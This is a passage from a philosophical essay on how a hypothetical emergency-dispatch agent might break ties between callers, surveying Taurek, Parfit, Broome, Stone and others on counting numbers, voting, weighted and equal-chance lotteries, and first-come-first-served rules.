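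Suppose that Ana and Ben are in danger, while Cara is safe and has no stake in the outcome. Both voting rules give a tie. If Cara then falls ill at Ben's address, majority rule sends the ambulance to Ben and Cara, but unanimity rule still gives a tie because Ana disagrees. Kamm objects that unanimity rule is not responsive. Muñoz replies that equality doesn't require responsiveness. Unanimity rule gives Ana, Ben and Cara the same veto, and any of them could use it in Ana's position. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority also treats voters alike without being responsive. Under that rule, a three-to-two vote is a tie, and it remains a tie if one of the three switches sides.

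Neither Parfit nor Taurek can win the argument by appealing to equality alone. Saving the pair still treats Ana as an equal, since she would have benefited from the same rule in Ben's place, and tossing a coin still treats Cara as an equal.

Kamm has another argument that does not add anything up. Saving both Ben and Cara is better than saving Ben alone, because it is better for Cara and worse for nobody. Saving Ben alone is exactly as good as saving Ana alone, because the only difference is who survives. So saving Ben and Cara is better than saving Ana. Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the claim that saving Ben is exactly as good as saving Ana. Taurek can say that their deaths are on a par, in Chang's sense, and that things on a par cannot simply be substituted for each other. Muñoz points out that Kamm and Parfit themselves regard different people's lives in roughly this way.

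Muñoz finds Taurek's view "bordering on incredible" but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count. Lawlor takes a middle position in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, holding that we can give weight to numbers and also value equal chances. A designer who accepts this could let the agent toss a coin between groups of nearly equal size, but would have to decide how large a difference in size should make the agent choose the larger group.

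### Giving each person a vote

For Muñoz, the election is only a comparison. Henning thinks that the people in danger really do have a claim to decide. Their need gives them a claim to help, but it also gives them a claim to a say in who receives it. Only one address can have the ambulance, whereas influence over the decision is something that everybody can share equally. Henning's argument has four premises:

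1. A rescuer should respect each affected person's equal claim to a say.
2. Respecting these claims means giving each person as much influence as impartiality permits.
3. Majority rule does this.
4. If each person votes for their own rescue, majority rule selects an option that saves at least as many people as any other.

The third premise relies on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. It shows that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The method must always return a verdict (possibly a tie), treat voters alike, treat the options alike, and respond to changes in votes. If each of the three callers votes for themselves, the pair wins by two votes to one.

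On this view, the larger group has priority only because of how people vote. Henning imagines three castaways, one on one island and two on another, who radio the captain of the only lifeboat to say that they have voted for a coin toss. Henning thinks the captain should toss the coin, even if the captain considers it a tragic mistake and even if the vote was not unanimous. In a real parallel, many countries put patients who need several organs on their waiting lists, although saving one of them typically means that several others go without. Henning sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected took part democratically in making the rule.

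Emergency callers have no time to vote. Henning says that a rescuer who cannot ask people what they would decide should go by the best estimate. In Henning's example, a friend's house is on fire and a neighbour cannot reach her. If she has often said that she would save her stamp collection first, the neighbour should save the stamps, even if she would be better off with her diary. A dispatch agent would naturally estimate that each caller would vote to be rescued. Designers could also ask the public in advance, though a whole town is a different electorate from three people who need an ambulance.

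Muñoz objects that Henning assumes responsiveness instead of deriving it from impartiality. A defender of Taurek can reply that unanimity rule instead lets people turn a defeat into a tie, and can ask why breaking ties should matter more than making them. A fairly good answer open to Henning is that if the callers disagree under unanimity rule, the choice passes to the rescuer or to a coin, so people who had a claim to decide have not decided. This answer makes responsiveness easier to defend for votes than for interests, but it doesn't show that majority rule is the only way to share influence. The callers' votes could also set the chances in a weighted lottery, an option that Henning considers and rejects.

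Voting also leads to a slightly different rule from the formula. If Ana has a 0.90 chance of being saved and Ben and Cara have 0.40 each, self-interested voters would still send the ambulance to the pair, although the expected number saved is higher at Ana's address. Henning's argument therefore supports counting people, which matches adding up their chances only when those chances are roughly equal.

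### What people would choose without knowing their place

An argument about ignorance supports the formula more directly. Suppose three people will need rescue, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. If rescue is certain to succeed, the greater-number rule gives each person a 2/3 chance of survival, because that is their chance of being one of the two. A coin toss gives them a 1/2 chance in any position. The table adds the ambulance's survival estimates and shows what happens once people learn their positions.

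| Policy | Chance of survival, place unknown, rescue certain | Chance of survival, place unknown, ambulance estimates | Chance of rescue for someone who knows they are alone | Chance of rescue for someone who knows they are in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-number rule | 2/3 | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 0.29 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always save the single person | 1/3 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |

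If someone is equally likely to be any of n people, their chance of survival under option o is E(o)/n, where E(o) is the expected number saved. The option with the highest expected number saved therefore gives them the best chance, even when the individual chances differ. In a choice between saving two people and saving one, all three have a selfish reason to accept the greater-number rule in advance, even if they don't believe that two deaths are worse than one.

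Taurek accepts this reasoning. He imagines a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a few at the south end and one Coast Guard ship halfway between. He allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north. The ship belongs to all the islanders, who have equal claims to its use, and they could have agreed in advance to a policy of saving the most people because it gave each of them the best chance of rescue. The captain's duty would come from that agreement. A public ambulance is much more like the Coast Guard ship than like a privately owned drug, so a dispatch agent could follow the greater-number rule without contradicting Taurek's view.

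Barnett, in *Save the Five*, tries to extend the result to rescues that nobody planned for. In a three-person version of the case, chance has already put one person on a small island and two on a larger one, and the rescuer doesn't know who is where. For one of the three, Alex, the rescuer can choose a rescue that happens only if Alex is alone, a 1/3 chance, or one that happens only if Alex is in the pair, a 2/3 chance. If the choice affects nobody else, the rescuer should clearly give Alex the better chance. Making the same choice for all three people amounts to sending the boat to the larger island. Barnett uses six people, which gives 64 combinations of individual choices, and shows that every combination except saving the five gives somebody a 1/6 chance when they could have had 5/6 without lowering anyone else's chance.

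A follower of Taurek could say that this duty exists only when all 64 combinations are available, and lapses when the rescuer can only choose between the islands. Barnett finds this odd, because removing combinations the rescuer was never going to choose would then remove the duty to save the five.

The more natural reply is that the case changes once the rescuer knows who is where. Taurek sees this difficulty in his own example. Southerners who already know that they live in the smaller settlement know that a policy of saving the most people will work against them, and he thinks they could reasonably hold out for a better chance or a lower contribution. The same is true of Ana if she lives alone. When rescue is certain, a person with probability r of being the single caller survives with probability 1 − r under the greater-number rule and 1/2 under a coin toss. The rule is better for that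 person only if r is below 1/2. If places are assigned at random, r is 1/3, but for someone who is nearly always alone it may be close to 1.

Parfit thinks that Taurek's argument about contributions proves too much. If five people asked David to help pay for a rescue service that would save their lives rather than his umbrella, that would be unfair too, but nobody would toss a coin between five lives and an umbrella. Parfit's solution is for the five to pay David's share. This answers the complaint about money, but it gives David no chance of rescue, so it will not satisfy someone who believes he has a claim to one. Muñoz mentions Kamm's separate worry that reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance also seems to rule out moral principles that Taurek's critics accept, such as the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harm from merely foreseen harm.

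Barnett asks what a rescuer would have to learn to lose the duty to save the larger group. It seems absurd that learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order could be enough, and learning a full name or seeing a photograph doesn't seem much better. Detailed knowledge of everyone's life might make a difference, but rescuers rarely know that much about strangers. Barnett concludes that the numbers do count in ordinary rescues of strangers.

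That is a good reply to a rescuer who claims that learning Ana's name changes everything. It is a weaker reply to Ana, because Barnett presumes that only the rescuer's knowledge matters, while the southerners' complaint is based on what they know about themselves. Designers who write a dispatch rule don't know who will call, so they can say that it gives a randomly chosen caller the best chance. But they can't say this to every resident if call records show that people who live alone, or in remote houses, are regularly in the smaller group.

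## Drawing lots with equal or weighted chances

Once Cara is waiting with Ben, the greater-number rule leaves Ana with no chance of getting the ambulance. A draw would give her a chance, but it would sometimes save one person when the ambulance could have saved two. A draw needs a defence even between Ana and Ben alone, because chance decides who dies. Broome defends drawing lots as a way to treat people with equal claims equally, while the political scientist Peter Stone defends it as a way to keep bad reasons out of the decision. Both defences support a coin toss when two claims are equal, but they lead to different advice when one claim is slightly stronger.

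### Equal treatment

Utility theory gives no reason to toss a coin, even if saving Ana and saving Ben would be equally good. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this conflicts with people's beliefs about fairness. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) also found the utilitarian approach inadequate, and his own theory is meant to explain what tossing a coin adds.

In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller presents Broome's theory as having a single principle, that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. If Ana and Ben have equal claims to an ambulance, the perfectly fair course is to send it to neither, because then neither gets more than the other. Broome doesn't recommend this, because claims also give a separate reason to satisfy them, and here that reason is strong enough to justify some unfairness.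 A coin toss gives Ana and Ben equal chances but an unequal result, so it is fairer than simply choosing Ana but less fair than helping neither.

Whether the benefit justifies the unfairness depends on the case. Piller imagines children who would rather miss a family outing than see a sibling win the draw for where to go. On Broome's theory, their objection is reasonable. A parent might cancel the trip to avoid the unfairness, but nobody would cancel an ambulance for that reason.

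Many readers understand Broome differently, as holding that a chance of a good is a smaller amount of the good. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager do defend lotteries this way: if there are G units of a good and P people with equal claims, each person receives a G/P chance as an equal share. But after the chances are shared out, the whole ambulance still goes to one person. Broome invites the comparison by calling a chance "a surrogate satisfaction of her claim", but Piller thinks the phrase has misled people. On Piller's reading, the draw partly satisfies the demand for equal treatment. This version is easier to defend because it lets Broome accept that Ben, if he loses the toss, has received nothing he can use.

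### Keeping bad reasons out

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone examines three common reasons for drawing lots: that no option is clearly best, that a draw is fair, and that it affects people's incentives. Stone argues that all three depend on one "sanitizing effect", which is that a draw uses no reasons, so neither bad nor good ones can influence the result. A review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that lots should be drawn when the bad reasons this keeps out outweigh the good ones.

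When claims are exactly tied, there is no good reason to choose one person that a draw could override, so even a slight risk of bias favours a draw. This argument is weaker if bias is already impossible. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, argues that fair treatment depends on the intentions of whoever allocates the good. Suppose designers make the agent serve the lower case number, without knowing who tends to get low numbers or wishing to favour anybody. A coin toss would then seem to exclude no bad reason. Broome can still object that the person with the higher number had no chance. Stone's argument is stronger again if the agent is a language model, because the model may favour some callers on grounds that its designers neither intended nor noticed.

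Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, combines the two defences. He compares three ways of allocating places at a popular school: selecting pupils on merit, auctioning the places and drawing lots. Selection on merit measures how strong people's claims are, so it cannot separate equal claims. An auction would allocate places by parents' wealth. A lottery excludes such influences, but for Saunders it is fair because it gives each child an equal chance, the second-best thing to a place.

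Saunders defends this with the case of a school that chooses between two children who differ only in race, and always admits the white child over the black child. Someone who imagined being equally likely to be either child would have no complaint, since the policy gives them the same 50% chance as a coin toss. Saunders answers that nobody is actually equally likely to be either child. The black child already knows who he is and can reasonably reject the policy, but neither child can reasonably reject a coin toss.

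For Saunders, a lottery can be fair even if its result is already physically determined. If somebody has already tossed a coin and covered it, calling heads or tails is still fair, and so is using a biased coin if nobody knows which side it favours. Spiekermann's condition, that the loser could easily have won, is stricter. A secret list of residents, shuffled once in January and used to settle every tie that year, gives them equal chances as far as anybody knows, but someone near the bottom will lose nearly every tie until the year ends. A fresh draw for each tie satisfies both philosophers.

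### When one claim is slightly stronger

For a good that nobody can divide, Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes Broome's principle as a formula:

chance of winning = strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all the claims.

If the strength of a claim were the caller's estimated chance of survival, Ana would have a 50.8% chance (0.60/1.18) of getting the ambulance and Ben a 49.2% chance. This weighted lottery would save 0.5902 lives on average, compared with 0.59 for a fair coin, so weighting makes almost no difference when claims are this close.

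Hooker objects to lotteries when claims are far apart. If one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger, Hooker would give it to her. Piller agrees, and argues that Broome can agree too, because denying a person the chance his claim deserves is one kind of unfairness and letting the weaker claim win is another. With claims of 51 and 49, taking away the 49% chance is the greater unfairness, so a lottery is better. With claims of 90 and 10, Piller thinks a win for the weaker claim would be the greater unfairness. Broome recommends lotteries only for claims that are equal or roughly equal.

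This is a good argument for having a tie margin, though it leaves the size of the margin to judgement. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, would have no margin. He argues that Broome is wrong to weigh fair chances against fair outcomes, and that chances should count only in choosing between options whose outcomes are equally fair. On his view, if Ana's claim is even slightly stronger, she should get the ambulance without a coin toss.

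Lazenby's view is still more favorable to lotteries than Stone's in one respect. He counts a chance as something a person has had even if they lose the draw, which explains why it can be fair to give the next chance to someone else.

Broome answers that if two people are equally needy, each should have a 50% chance, and it is implausible that one of them should lose that whole chance by becoming minutely less needy. He adds that fairness would be a strangely weak consideration if any difference in claims, however small, could outweigh it. Piller finds this convincing but concedes that an opponent would say it assumes its conclusion. The disagreement affects the tie margin directly, because designers who follow Broome can give Ben a chance even if they are sure that Ana's claim is 0.02 stronger, while those who follow Lazenby can do so only if they have doubts about that difference.

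James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raise the more practical objection that nobody can calculate the weights. Most people agree that losing an arm is worse than losing a finger, but they cannot say how many times worse, and fairness cannot require the impossible. Sharadin replies that the formula needs only relative strengths. When two people will both die without the medicine, the strengths of their claims cancel out and each gets a 1/2 chance, whatever number represents a life. Sharadin adds that any theory of fairness requires comparing strengths when a good such as grain can be divided, since nobody would give all of it to the person with the slightly stronger claim. If people cannot measure claims, they have a reason to use approximate rules, as they do when they cannot state their exact degree of belief in something, but the principle could still be true.

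That is a sound defence of the theory, but it gives little help to someone who has to set the odds. When pressed to compare the arm with the finger, Piller puts the stronger claim's chance anywhere from about 75% to 98%, and suggests picking a number from that range at random and using it to weight the lottery. A dispatch agent can avoid most of this problem by holding an equal-chance lottery when the claims fall within the tie margin and serving the stronger claim when they don't. Its designers still have to measure the gap between two claims, but they never have to decide how many lost fingers are as bad as a death.

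### One person against two

A *proportional lottery* weights the draw by the number of people in each group, rather than by the strength of their claims. If Ana is at one address and Ben and Cara are at another, the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. The table compares this lottery with a coin toss and the greater-number rule, first assuming that rescue is certain and then using the survival estimates.

| Rule | Ana's chance of rescue | Ben's and Cara's chance of rescue | Expected number saved, rescue certain | Expected number saved, ambulance estimates |
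|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| Greater-number rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.16 |

As the larger group grows, the proportional lottery loses a smaller share of the lives that the greater-number rule would save. If one person is alone, n people are together, and the chosen side is certain to be rescued, the lottery saves (n² + 1)/(n + 1) people on average. That is (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer than under the greater-number rule, a difference of always less than one person. A coin toss saves (n − 1)/2 fewer. With 50 people together, the lottery saves 49.04 people on average and the coin toss saves 25.5, but the person alone has about a 2% chance of rescue under the lottery, compared with 50% under the coin toss.

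The philosopher Jens Timmermann reached the same chances in 2004 without adding people's claims together. His *individualist lottery* uses a wheel of fortune with one equal sector for each person. If the wheel stops at Ana, the rescuer saves her. If it stops at Ben or Cara, the rescuer goes to save that person and then has to save the other too, because doing so requires no further sacrifice. Ben and Cara therefore each have a 2/3 chance of being saved, since two of the three sectors send the rescuer to them. This answers Kamm's complaint that a coin toss ignores the extra person, because Cara's presence adds a sector to the wheel.

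The wheel does not give everyone an equal chance of rescue. Ben's chance is twice Ana's because he is in a larger group, although his claim is no stronger. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) argues that people who reject consequentialism, the view that only results matter, should toss a coin in such cases if they draw lots at all. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five. He still recommends saving the five without a toss, because the good of saving them outweighs the unfairness.

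Broome's theory therefore gives little support for weighting a draw by group size, although people often associate him with weighted lotteries. On his view, equal chances are fairer, and the number of lives is a separate consideration that may be strong enough to override fairness. He offers no formula for how many extra lives are enough.

### When the groups overlap

The individualist and proportional lotteries give the same chances as long as everybody belongs to exactly one group. They can differ when a person could be saved as part of several groups. Suppose four people are stranded on one island and two on another, and a lifeboat with three seats can reach only one island. It could save the pair or any of four different trios, so there are five possible groups to save.

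A proportional lottery over these groups gives each of the four trios a weight of 3 and the pair a weight of 2, for a total of 14, so the pair's chance is 2/14, or 1/7. In the individualist lottery, the rescuer first draws one of six names, so the pair's chance is 2/6, or 1/3. If the name belongs to one of the other four, the rescuer keeps drawing from the people who could join that person until the boat is full. Each trio then has a chance of 1/6.

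| Rule | Chance that the boat goes to the pair | Chance of rescue for each of the four | Chance of rescue for each of the pair | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| Proportional lottery over all five groups | 1/7 | 9/14 | 1/7 | 2.86 |
| Equal chance of rescue for everyone | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 2.57 |
| Greater-number rule, seats drawn by lot | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 3 |

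The proportional lottery gives the pair a low chance because it counts each of the four people three times, once for every trio they belong to. If designers listed the two islands as the options and weighted them by population, the pair's chance would be 1/3 again. A rule is bad for software if its result depends on how someone lists the options. The individualist lottery avoids this problem by counting each person once.

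Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, use a case with this structure to argue against a common definition of weighted lotteries, which requires larger groups to have higher chances than smaller ones. Here the pair has a chance of 1/3 and each trio only 1/6. They show that any lottery that gives each person equal influence and satisfies anonymity must produce this result. The result looks less strange given that the trios are four ways of filling the same boat, which still goes to the larger island two times out of three.

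Larger overlap cases are more troubling. The philosopher Gerard Vong (2020) imagines 1,000 people and a rescuer who can save the first 500, the last 500 or any two people. In the individualist lottery, the first person drawn belongs to one of the large groups, along with 499 of the other 999 people. If the second person drawn is one of those 499, the rescuer must save all 500. Otherwise, only the two people drawn survive. The chance of this is 500/999, slightly more than half, and Vong calls this distribution of chances deeply implausible.

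Vong's alternative is the *exclusive composition-sensitive lottery*. It gives each person an equal share of the total probability, then divides that share among the groups the person belongs to. A group gets more of a person's share if more of its members also belong to some group without that person. In the case of the 1,000, this raises the chance of saving 500 people to about 67%. But Tank and colleagues show that if the rescuer can save any three people instead of any two, Vong's lottery saves 500 only about 25% of the time. Vong's criticism of Timmermann therefore applies to his own proposal too.

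They also show that the problem doesn't depend on overlap. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting in 500 separate pairs and another 500 are together in one group. Any lottery that gives everyone equal influence has a 1/3 chance of choosing the 500 and a 2/3 chance of choosing some pair. It saves 168 people on average, 332 fewer than the greater-number rule. So although the proportional lottery saves only slightly fewer people than that rule in a choice between two groups, it can save far fewer when there are many small ones.

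Tank and colleagues keep the requirement of equal influence but no longer require a lottery to pass a fixed test on numbers. They suggest comparing lotteries by the expected number saved, divided by the largest number that could be saved at once. They cannot construct a case in which the individualist lottery beats Vong's on this measure. In the version with trios, the individualist lottery scores 0.2538 and Vong's scores 0.2541. When an ambulance must choose between separate addresses, both lotteries give each person one equal sector, so designers can leave out Vong's more complicated procedure unless their vehicles have too few seats.

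### Whether the moment of decision matters

Bradley (2009), in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, tries to refute all of these lotteries with one story. The Joker holds three hostages and tells Batman that he will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman must choose in advance which group to save. He believes in giving everyone the greatest equal chance, so he chooses the pair, which gives each hostage a 2/3 chance of survival. A coin flip would give each of them 1/2, and Timmermann's wheel would give each 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

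The Joker then makes the division, and Carol is alone. At one o'clock he says that he has lost the form and Batman must fill in another. Batman's principle now seems to require a coin toss, since choosing the larger group would leave Carol with no chance. Bradley finds this absurd, because Batman knew at noon that somebody would end up alone, and learning that it is Carol gives him no reason to change his answer. Bradley concludes that Batman should save the greater number both times, and that any rule that might lead him to do otherwise is wrong.

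Almeida (2010), in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives*, accepts the coin toss and denies that it is absurd, because the objective chances have changed. At noon Batman could give each hostage a 2/3 chance of survival. By one o'clock he can't, because choosing the larger group now means certain death for whoever is alone. He knows this whether or not he has seen who that is.

Lang and Lawlor (2013) think, in *In Defense of Batman*, that Batman should usually repeat his first answer, and that someone who believes in equal chances can explain why. Suppose there were only two hostages, Batman tossed a coin, Bob won, and the Joker then lost the form. Tossing again would put Bob back in danger after a fair procedure had taken him out of it. Batman's choice at noon likewise protected whoever would be in the larger group. If the Joker had secretly divided the hostages before noon and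 ignored the form, the choice would have protected nobody. In that case, Lang and Lawlor would let Batman toss a coin at one o'clock.

Bradley had anticipated a similar reply, that the random division had already given Carol her chance. He objects that by the same reasoning, a rescuer would have to save the larger of two stranded groups if random currents had carried people to their islands, but not if the currents had been predictable. Lang and Lawlor's argument avoids this objection because it depends on Batman's own earlier decision, and the island case involves no such decision. Their reply defeats the claim that the story refutes equal chances, but it doesn't show, and they don't claim, that equal chances are better than saving the greater number.

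If a dispatch agent draws lots to decide where to send a crew, Ben wins, and the message to the crew fails, the agent should send Ben's address again. A second draw would take away what Ben had fairly won. Also, if the system redrew after every failure, an operator who disliked a result could cause a failure to get a new draw.

### Callers who arrive after the draw

More people may also call after the draw but before the dispatch. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Kerguelen Feldblyum Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses a case in which two sailors fall into the sea and the ship has one buoy. The captain tosses a coin and the second sailor wins, but two more sailors fall in before the captain can throw the buoy.

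On Broome's original theory, the sailor who lost the first draw has already had a fair chance and drops out. The second sailor, who won, draws again with the two newcomers, all with equal chances. Over both draws, the first two sailors each had a 1/6 chance of the buoy and the newcomers each have 1/3, so falling in late doubles a sailor's chance. Vong would start again with all four at 1/4 each. That makes the chances equal but cancels the second sailor's win, and a sailor could win several draws and then drown because he lost the last one.

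Broome later suggested a third method, which Kerguelen Feldblyum Le Blevennec defends. The winner of the first draw takes over the chance the loser would have had in the second draw. Suppose two sailors are in the first draw and two newcomers join the second. The winner enters the second draw with a 1/2 chance and each newcomer with a 1/4 chance. Each of the four sailors then has a 1/4 chance over both draws, and the earlier win still counts. If the same sailor wins again and a fifth falls in, the winner has a 4/5 chance of keeping the buoy and the newcomer has a 1/5 chance of getting it.

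Programmers use *reservoir sampling* to pick one item at random from a stream of unknown length. A dispatch agent can use it to choose between callers with equal claims to an ambulance. When the nth tied caller appears before the ambulance has left, that caller should replace the current winner with probability 1/n. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how many people will call, and whenever it sends the ambulance, each tied caller so far has had an equal chance of getting it.

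### Why people resist lotteries

Brighton and Hove council in England caused a public outcry in 2007 when it decided to allocate some school places by lottery. Saunders suggests that people were uneasy because they wanted every child to get the same education, and a fair chance of a good school is a poor substitute. Philosophy Talk's *The Luck of the Draw*, an account of a radio discussion with Stone, offers another explanation, which is that most people cling to the idea that there must be principled reasons that could settle a matter, and a lottery seems to give up the search for them. Neither explanation rests on a survey, and an outcry in the newspapers doesn't show how many people object or whether they would object more when lives are at stake. People do accept lotteries for jury service and, in some places, for scarce medical treatments.

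The two explanations call for different responses. Someone who suspects that the agent overlooked a good reason can ask which facts it compared before it drew lots, and the answer may satisfy them. But if they think both Ana and Ben should have had an ambulance, they are objecting to the number of ambulances, and no method of breaking the tie will resolve that.

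## Serving whoever was noticed first or is nearest

Designers who want to avoid a lottery can have the agent serve whoever it noticed first or whoever is nearest, which lets an accident of time or place decide. Serving people in order has a long history in law. *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2013) cites the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required operators to send private messages in the order they received them, after government messages.

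Under either rule the agent can act at once, without a draw. Under the first-noticed rule, it also never calls a crew back from a rescue already begun, whereas under the proximity rule it might do so if a nearer person called for help while the crew was on the road. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) quotes the American Thoracic Society's defence of first come, first served in intensive care as "a natural lottery". A *natural lottery* is an accident of time or place that people treat as if it were a random draw, though some accidents deserve that treatment much more than others.

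### What the order of arrival is worth

John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, think it is a mistake to feel, as many people do, that whoever was there first has the stronger claim. A shopper with a full trolley would be angry if someone with two items stepped in front of her, but she wouldn't feel wronged if the same person used the express checkout. In both cases a later arrival leaves sooner for the sake of efficiency, but only the person who steps in front breaks the shop's rules. In another of their examples, a government announces that a commission will decide by the end of the week who gets a scarce flu drug, and frightened people immediately start queuing outside. John and Millum doubt that the commission would owe them anything for queuing.

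On this view, people in a queue owe it to each other to follow a rule that is already in force. Someone who cuts in takes advantage of everyone who held back, and an allocator who has promised to serve people in order has a strong reason to keep the promise. If the dispatch agent has told Ana that a crew is coming, it has a new reason to send the crew to her. These obligations don't help designers choose which rule to announce, and for that John and Millum look to efficiency, equality and fairness.

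First come, first served is efficient because the allocator can start as soon as one person is in line. A hospital holding a lottery for an intensive-care bed would have to wait for several patients to arrive, and some would get worse in the meantime. A reviewer suggested to John and Millum that the allocator could hold a lottery only when people compete. They answer that this would be no faster than a queue, would probably cost more to run, and would work only if people arrived in batches.

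Those answers are reasonable for a hospital but weak for software, which can make a random draw in a tiny fraction of a second. Reservoir sampling handles tied callers who turn up one at a time. If only Ana has called when the ambulance is ready, the agent sends it to her under either rule. If both have called, drawing between them delays nobody. The need for speed justifies not waiting for further callers, but it doesn't justify preferring the earlier of two callers the agent already knows about.

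The argument from equality concerns goods that keep arriving. John and Millum imagine that one kidney becomes available each day and two new patients each need one, all deteriorating at the same rate. If doctors treat them in order, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The average is still 1.5 days, but the squared differences from the average add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman published a proof in 1962 that serving people in order keeps this spread as small as possible without lengthening the total wait. That is a reason to book routine appointments in order of request. It doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because whichever of them isn't chosen will die before the next ambulance is available.

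### When a rescue has already begun

Suppose the ambulance is halfway to Ana when Ben calls. Persad and colleagues note that some people favour first come, first served in hospitals because it spares physicians from taking a respirator away from one patient to give it to a new arrival. A dispatcher can usually defend continuing to Ana without that principle, because the crew has already covered part of the distance and turning round would waste those minutes. The agent should recalculate both people's chances from the ambulance's present position, and will often find that their claims are no longer equal.

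If the claims are still tied, the promise to Ana is a reason to keep going, but it doesn't mean a rescuer may never stop. In *An ethical algorithm for rationing life sustaining treatment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Savulescu, Vergano and colleagues (2020) count treating a patient for a fixed trial period, then withdrawing treatment, among the defensible ways to share intensive care. So designers need a separate rule for diverting a crew, which sets how much stronger the new claim must be. They can adopt this rule even if the agent draws lots before any crew leaves, so the wish not to abandon people is not a reason to choose by arrival order at the outset.

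### Whether a queue is as fair as a draw

Persad and colleagues reject the comparison between first come, first served and a lottery. People who are well off hear about scarce treatments sooner, travel to them faster and can queue without worrying about work or child care. Powerful people can also corrupt the process by pushing to the front. Persad and colleagues call first come, first served "practically flawed" and would exclude it from any system of allocation. They would include lotteries, which ignore some relevant facts but don't let irrelevant ones affect the choice.

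Serving people in order of arrival can prevent favouritism, but so can a lottery. In 1962 a committee in Seattle chose patients for dialysis, then rare and expensive, partly by judging their worth to society. The University of Washington's *Resource Allocation* reports that the committee tended to favour popular, educated and devout people, and that many bioethicists thought a lottery or first come, first served would have been fairer. A common queue can also express equal standing. John and Millum cite the geographer Stuart Corbridge, who saw tribal women in eastern India wait for hours outside government offices while local political bosses walked straight in.

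John and Millum's main reply is that a queue gives people equal chances when it meets two conditions. The allocator must have no reason to think that one person is more likely than another to come first, and no one's place may depend on fixed characteristics such as their name or mobility. They imagine a short-staffed hospital where each inpatient has a button to call a nurse for non-urgent help. If everyone can press the button easily, serving patients in the order they press it is fair.

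Designers can meet the first condition just by never looking at their call records, because they then have no reason to expect anyone in particular to come first. That doesn't help the people who always call late. The second condition provides most of the protection, and designers need data to show that they have met it.

John and Millum add that rich people can manipulate lotteries too. Wealthy Americans can join organ waiting lists in several places, which gives them more chances of a match. But this manipulates what John and Millum call a natural lottery. An official who runs a formal draw can give each person one ticket, however many lists they are on. Persad and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about most real queues, though they go too far in excluding arrival order everywhere. If patients have equal access to call buttons, the complaint about wealth and power doesn't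 apply.

Savulescu and colleagues raise two other objections to using arrival order when there is too little treatment for everyone. The first is that more people die, because patients who arrive early with poor prospects and need long treatment take beds from later patients who would probably recover. This is a decisive objection to letting arrival order override a real difference between claims. The second is based on *temporal neutrality*, the principle that when a harm occurs should make no moral difference. If so, it is unfair for someone's treatment to depend on whether they fell ill early or late.

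Temporal neutrality shows that calling first doesn't make Ana's claim stronger, but it doesn't rule out using the order of calls instead of a coin toss. The side on which a coin lands makes no moral difference either, and it doesn't need to, because the claims are already equal. Savulescu and colleagues apparently agree, since they would allow either a lottery or first come, first served among patients with a similar prognosis.

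If arrival order is random, the reverse order is equally random. Haustein and Jox proposed "last come, first served" for a mental health centre in 2025. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, call the idea original and provocative, but think it shares the difficulties of other rules that experts deduce from principles. For Ana and Ben, reversing the order would be as fair as keeping it. But in a service that people use repeatedly, reversing the order would leave some of them waiting a very long time and reward callers for hanging up and trying again.

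### Arriving, asking and being detected

Being first can mean several things. In intensive care, John and Millum point out, it could mean being the first to fall ill, the first to reach the hospital or the first to receive a diagnosis. The same problem arises with emergency calls. Suppose the following happens just after ten o'clock:

| Event | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The call reaches the switchboard | 10:01:20 | 10:01:00 |
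| The caller says what is wrong | 10:01:40 | 10:02:10 |
| The agent recognises an emergency | 10:02:40 | 10:02:20 |

Ben arrived first, but Ana asked first because Ben was confused and took over a minute to explain himself. The agent still detected Ben's need first, because Ana had a bad line and its speech software took longer to transcribe her. John and Millum advise allocators to choose the starting point that best balances efficiency, equality and fairness, and to keep to it. Fluency and transcription don't affect the time a call reaches the switchboard, but using that time doesn't help someone who can't reach a phone.

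Taken literally, the first-noticed rule ranks people by when they were detected, which depends heavily on the designers' equipment. A search pattern can settle the order before anyone is in danger. If a drone always searches a flooded town from north to south, it will find the people in the north first. Starting at a random point doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the drone flies round a closed loop and reaches Ben's house a tenth of the loop after Ana's. It finds Ben first only if it starts in the short stretch between them, so his chance of being found first is 10% and Ana's is 90%. If the drone also chooses its direction at random, each has a 50% chance. With three or more people this may not be enough, because the drone will seldom begin with someone who has close neighbours on both sides.

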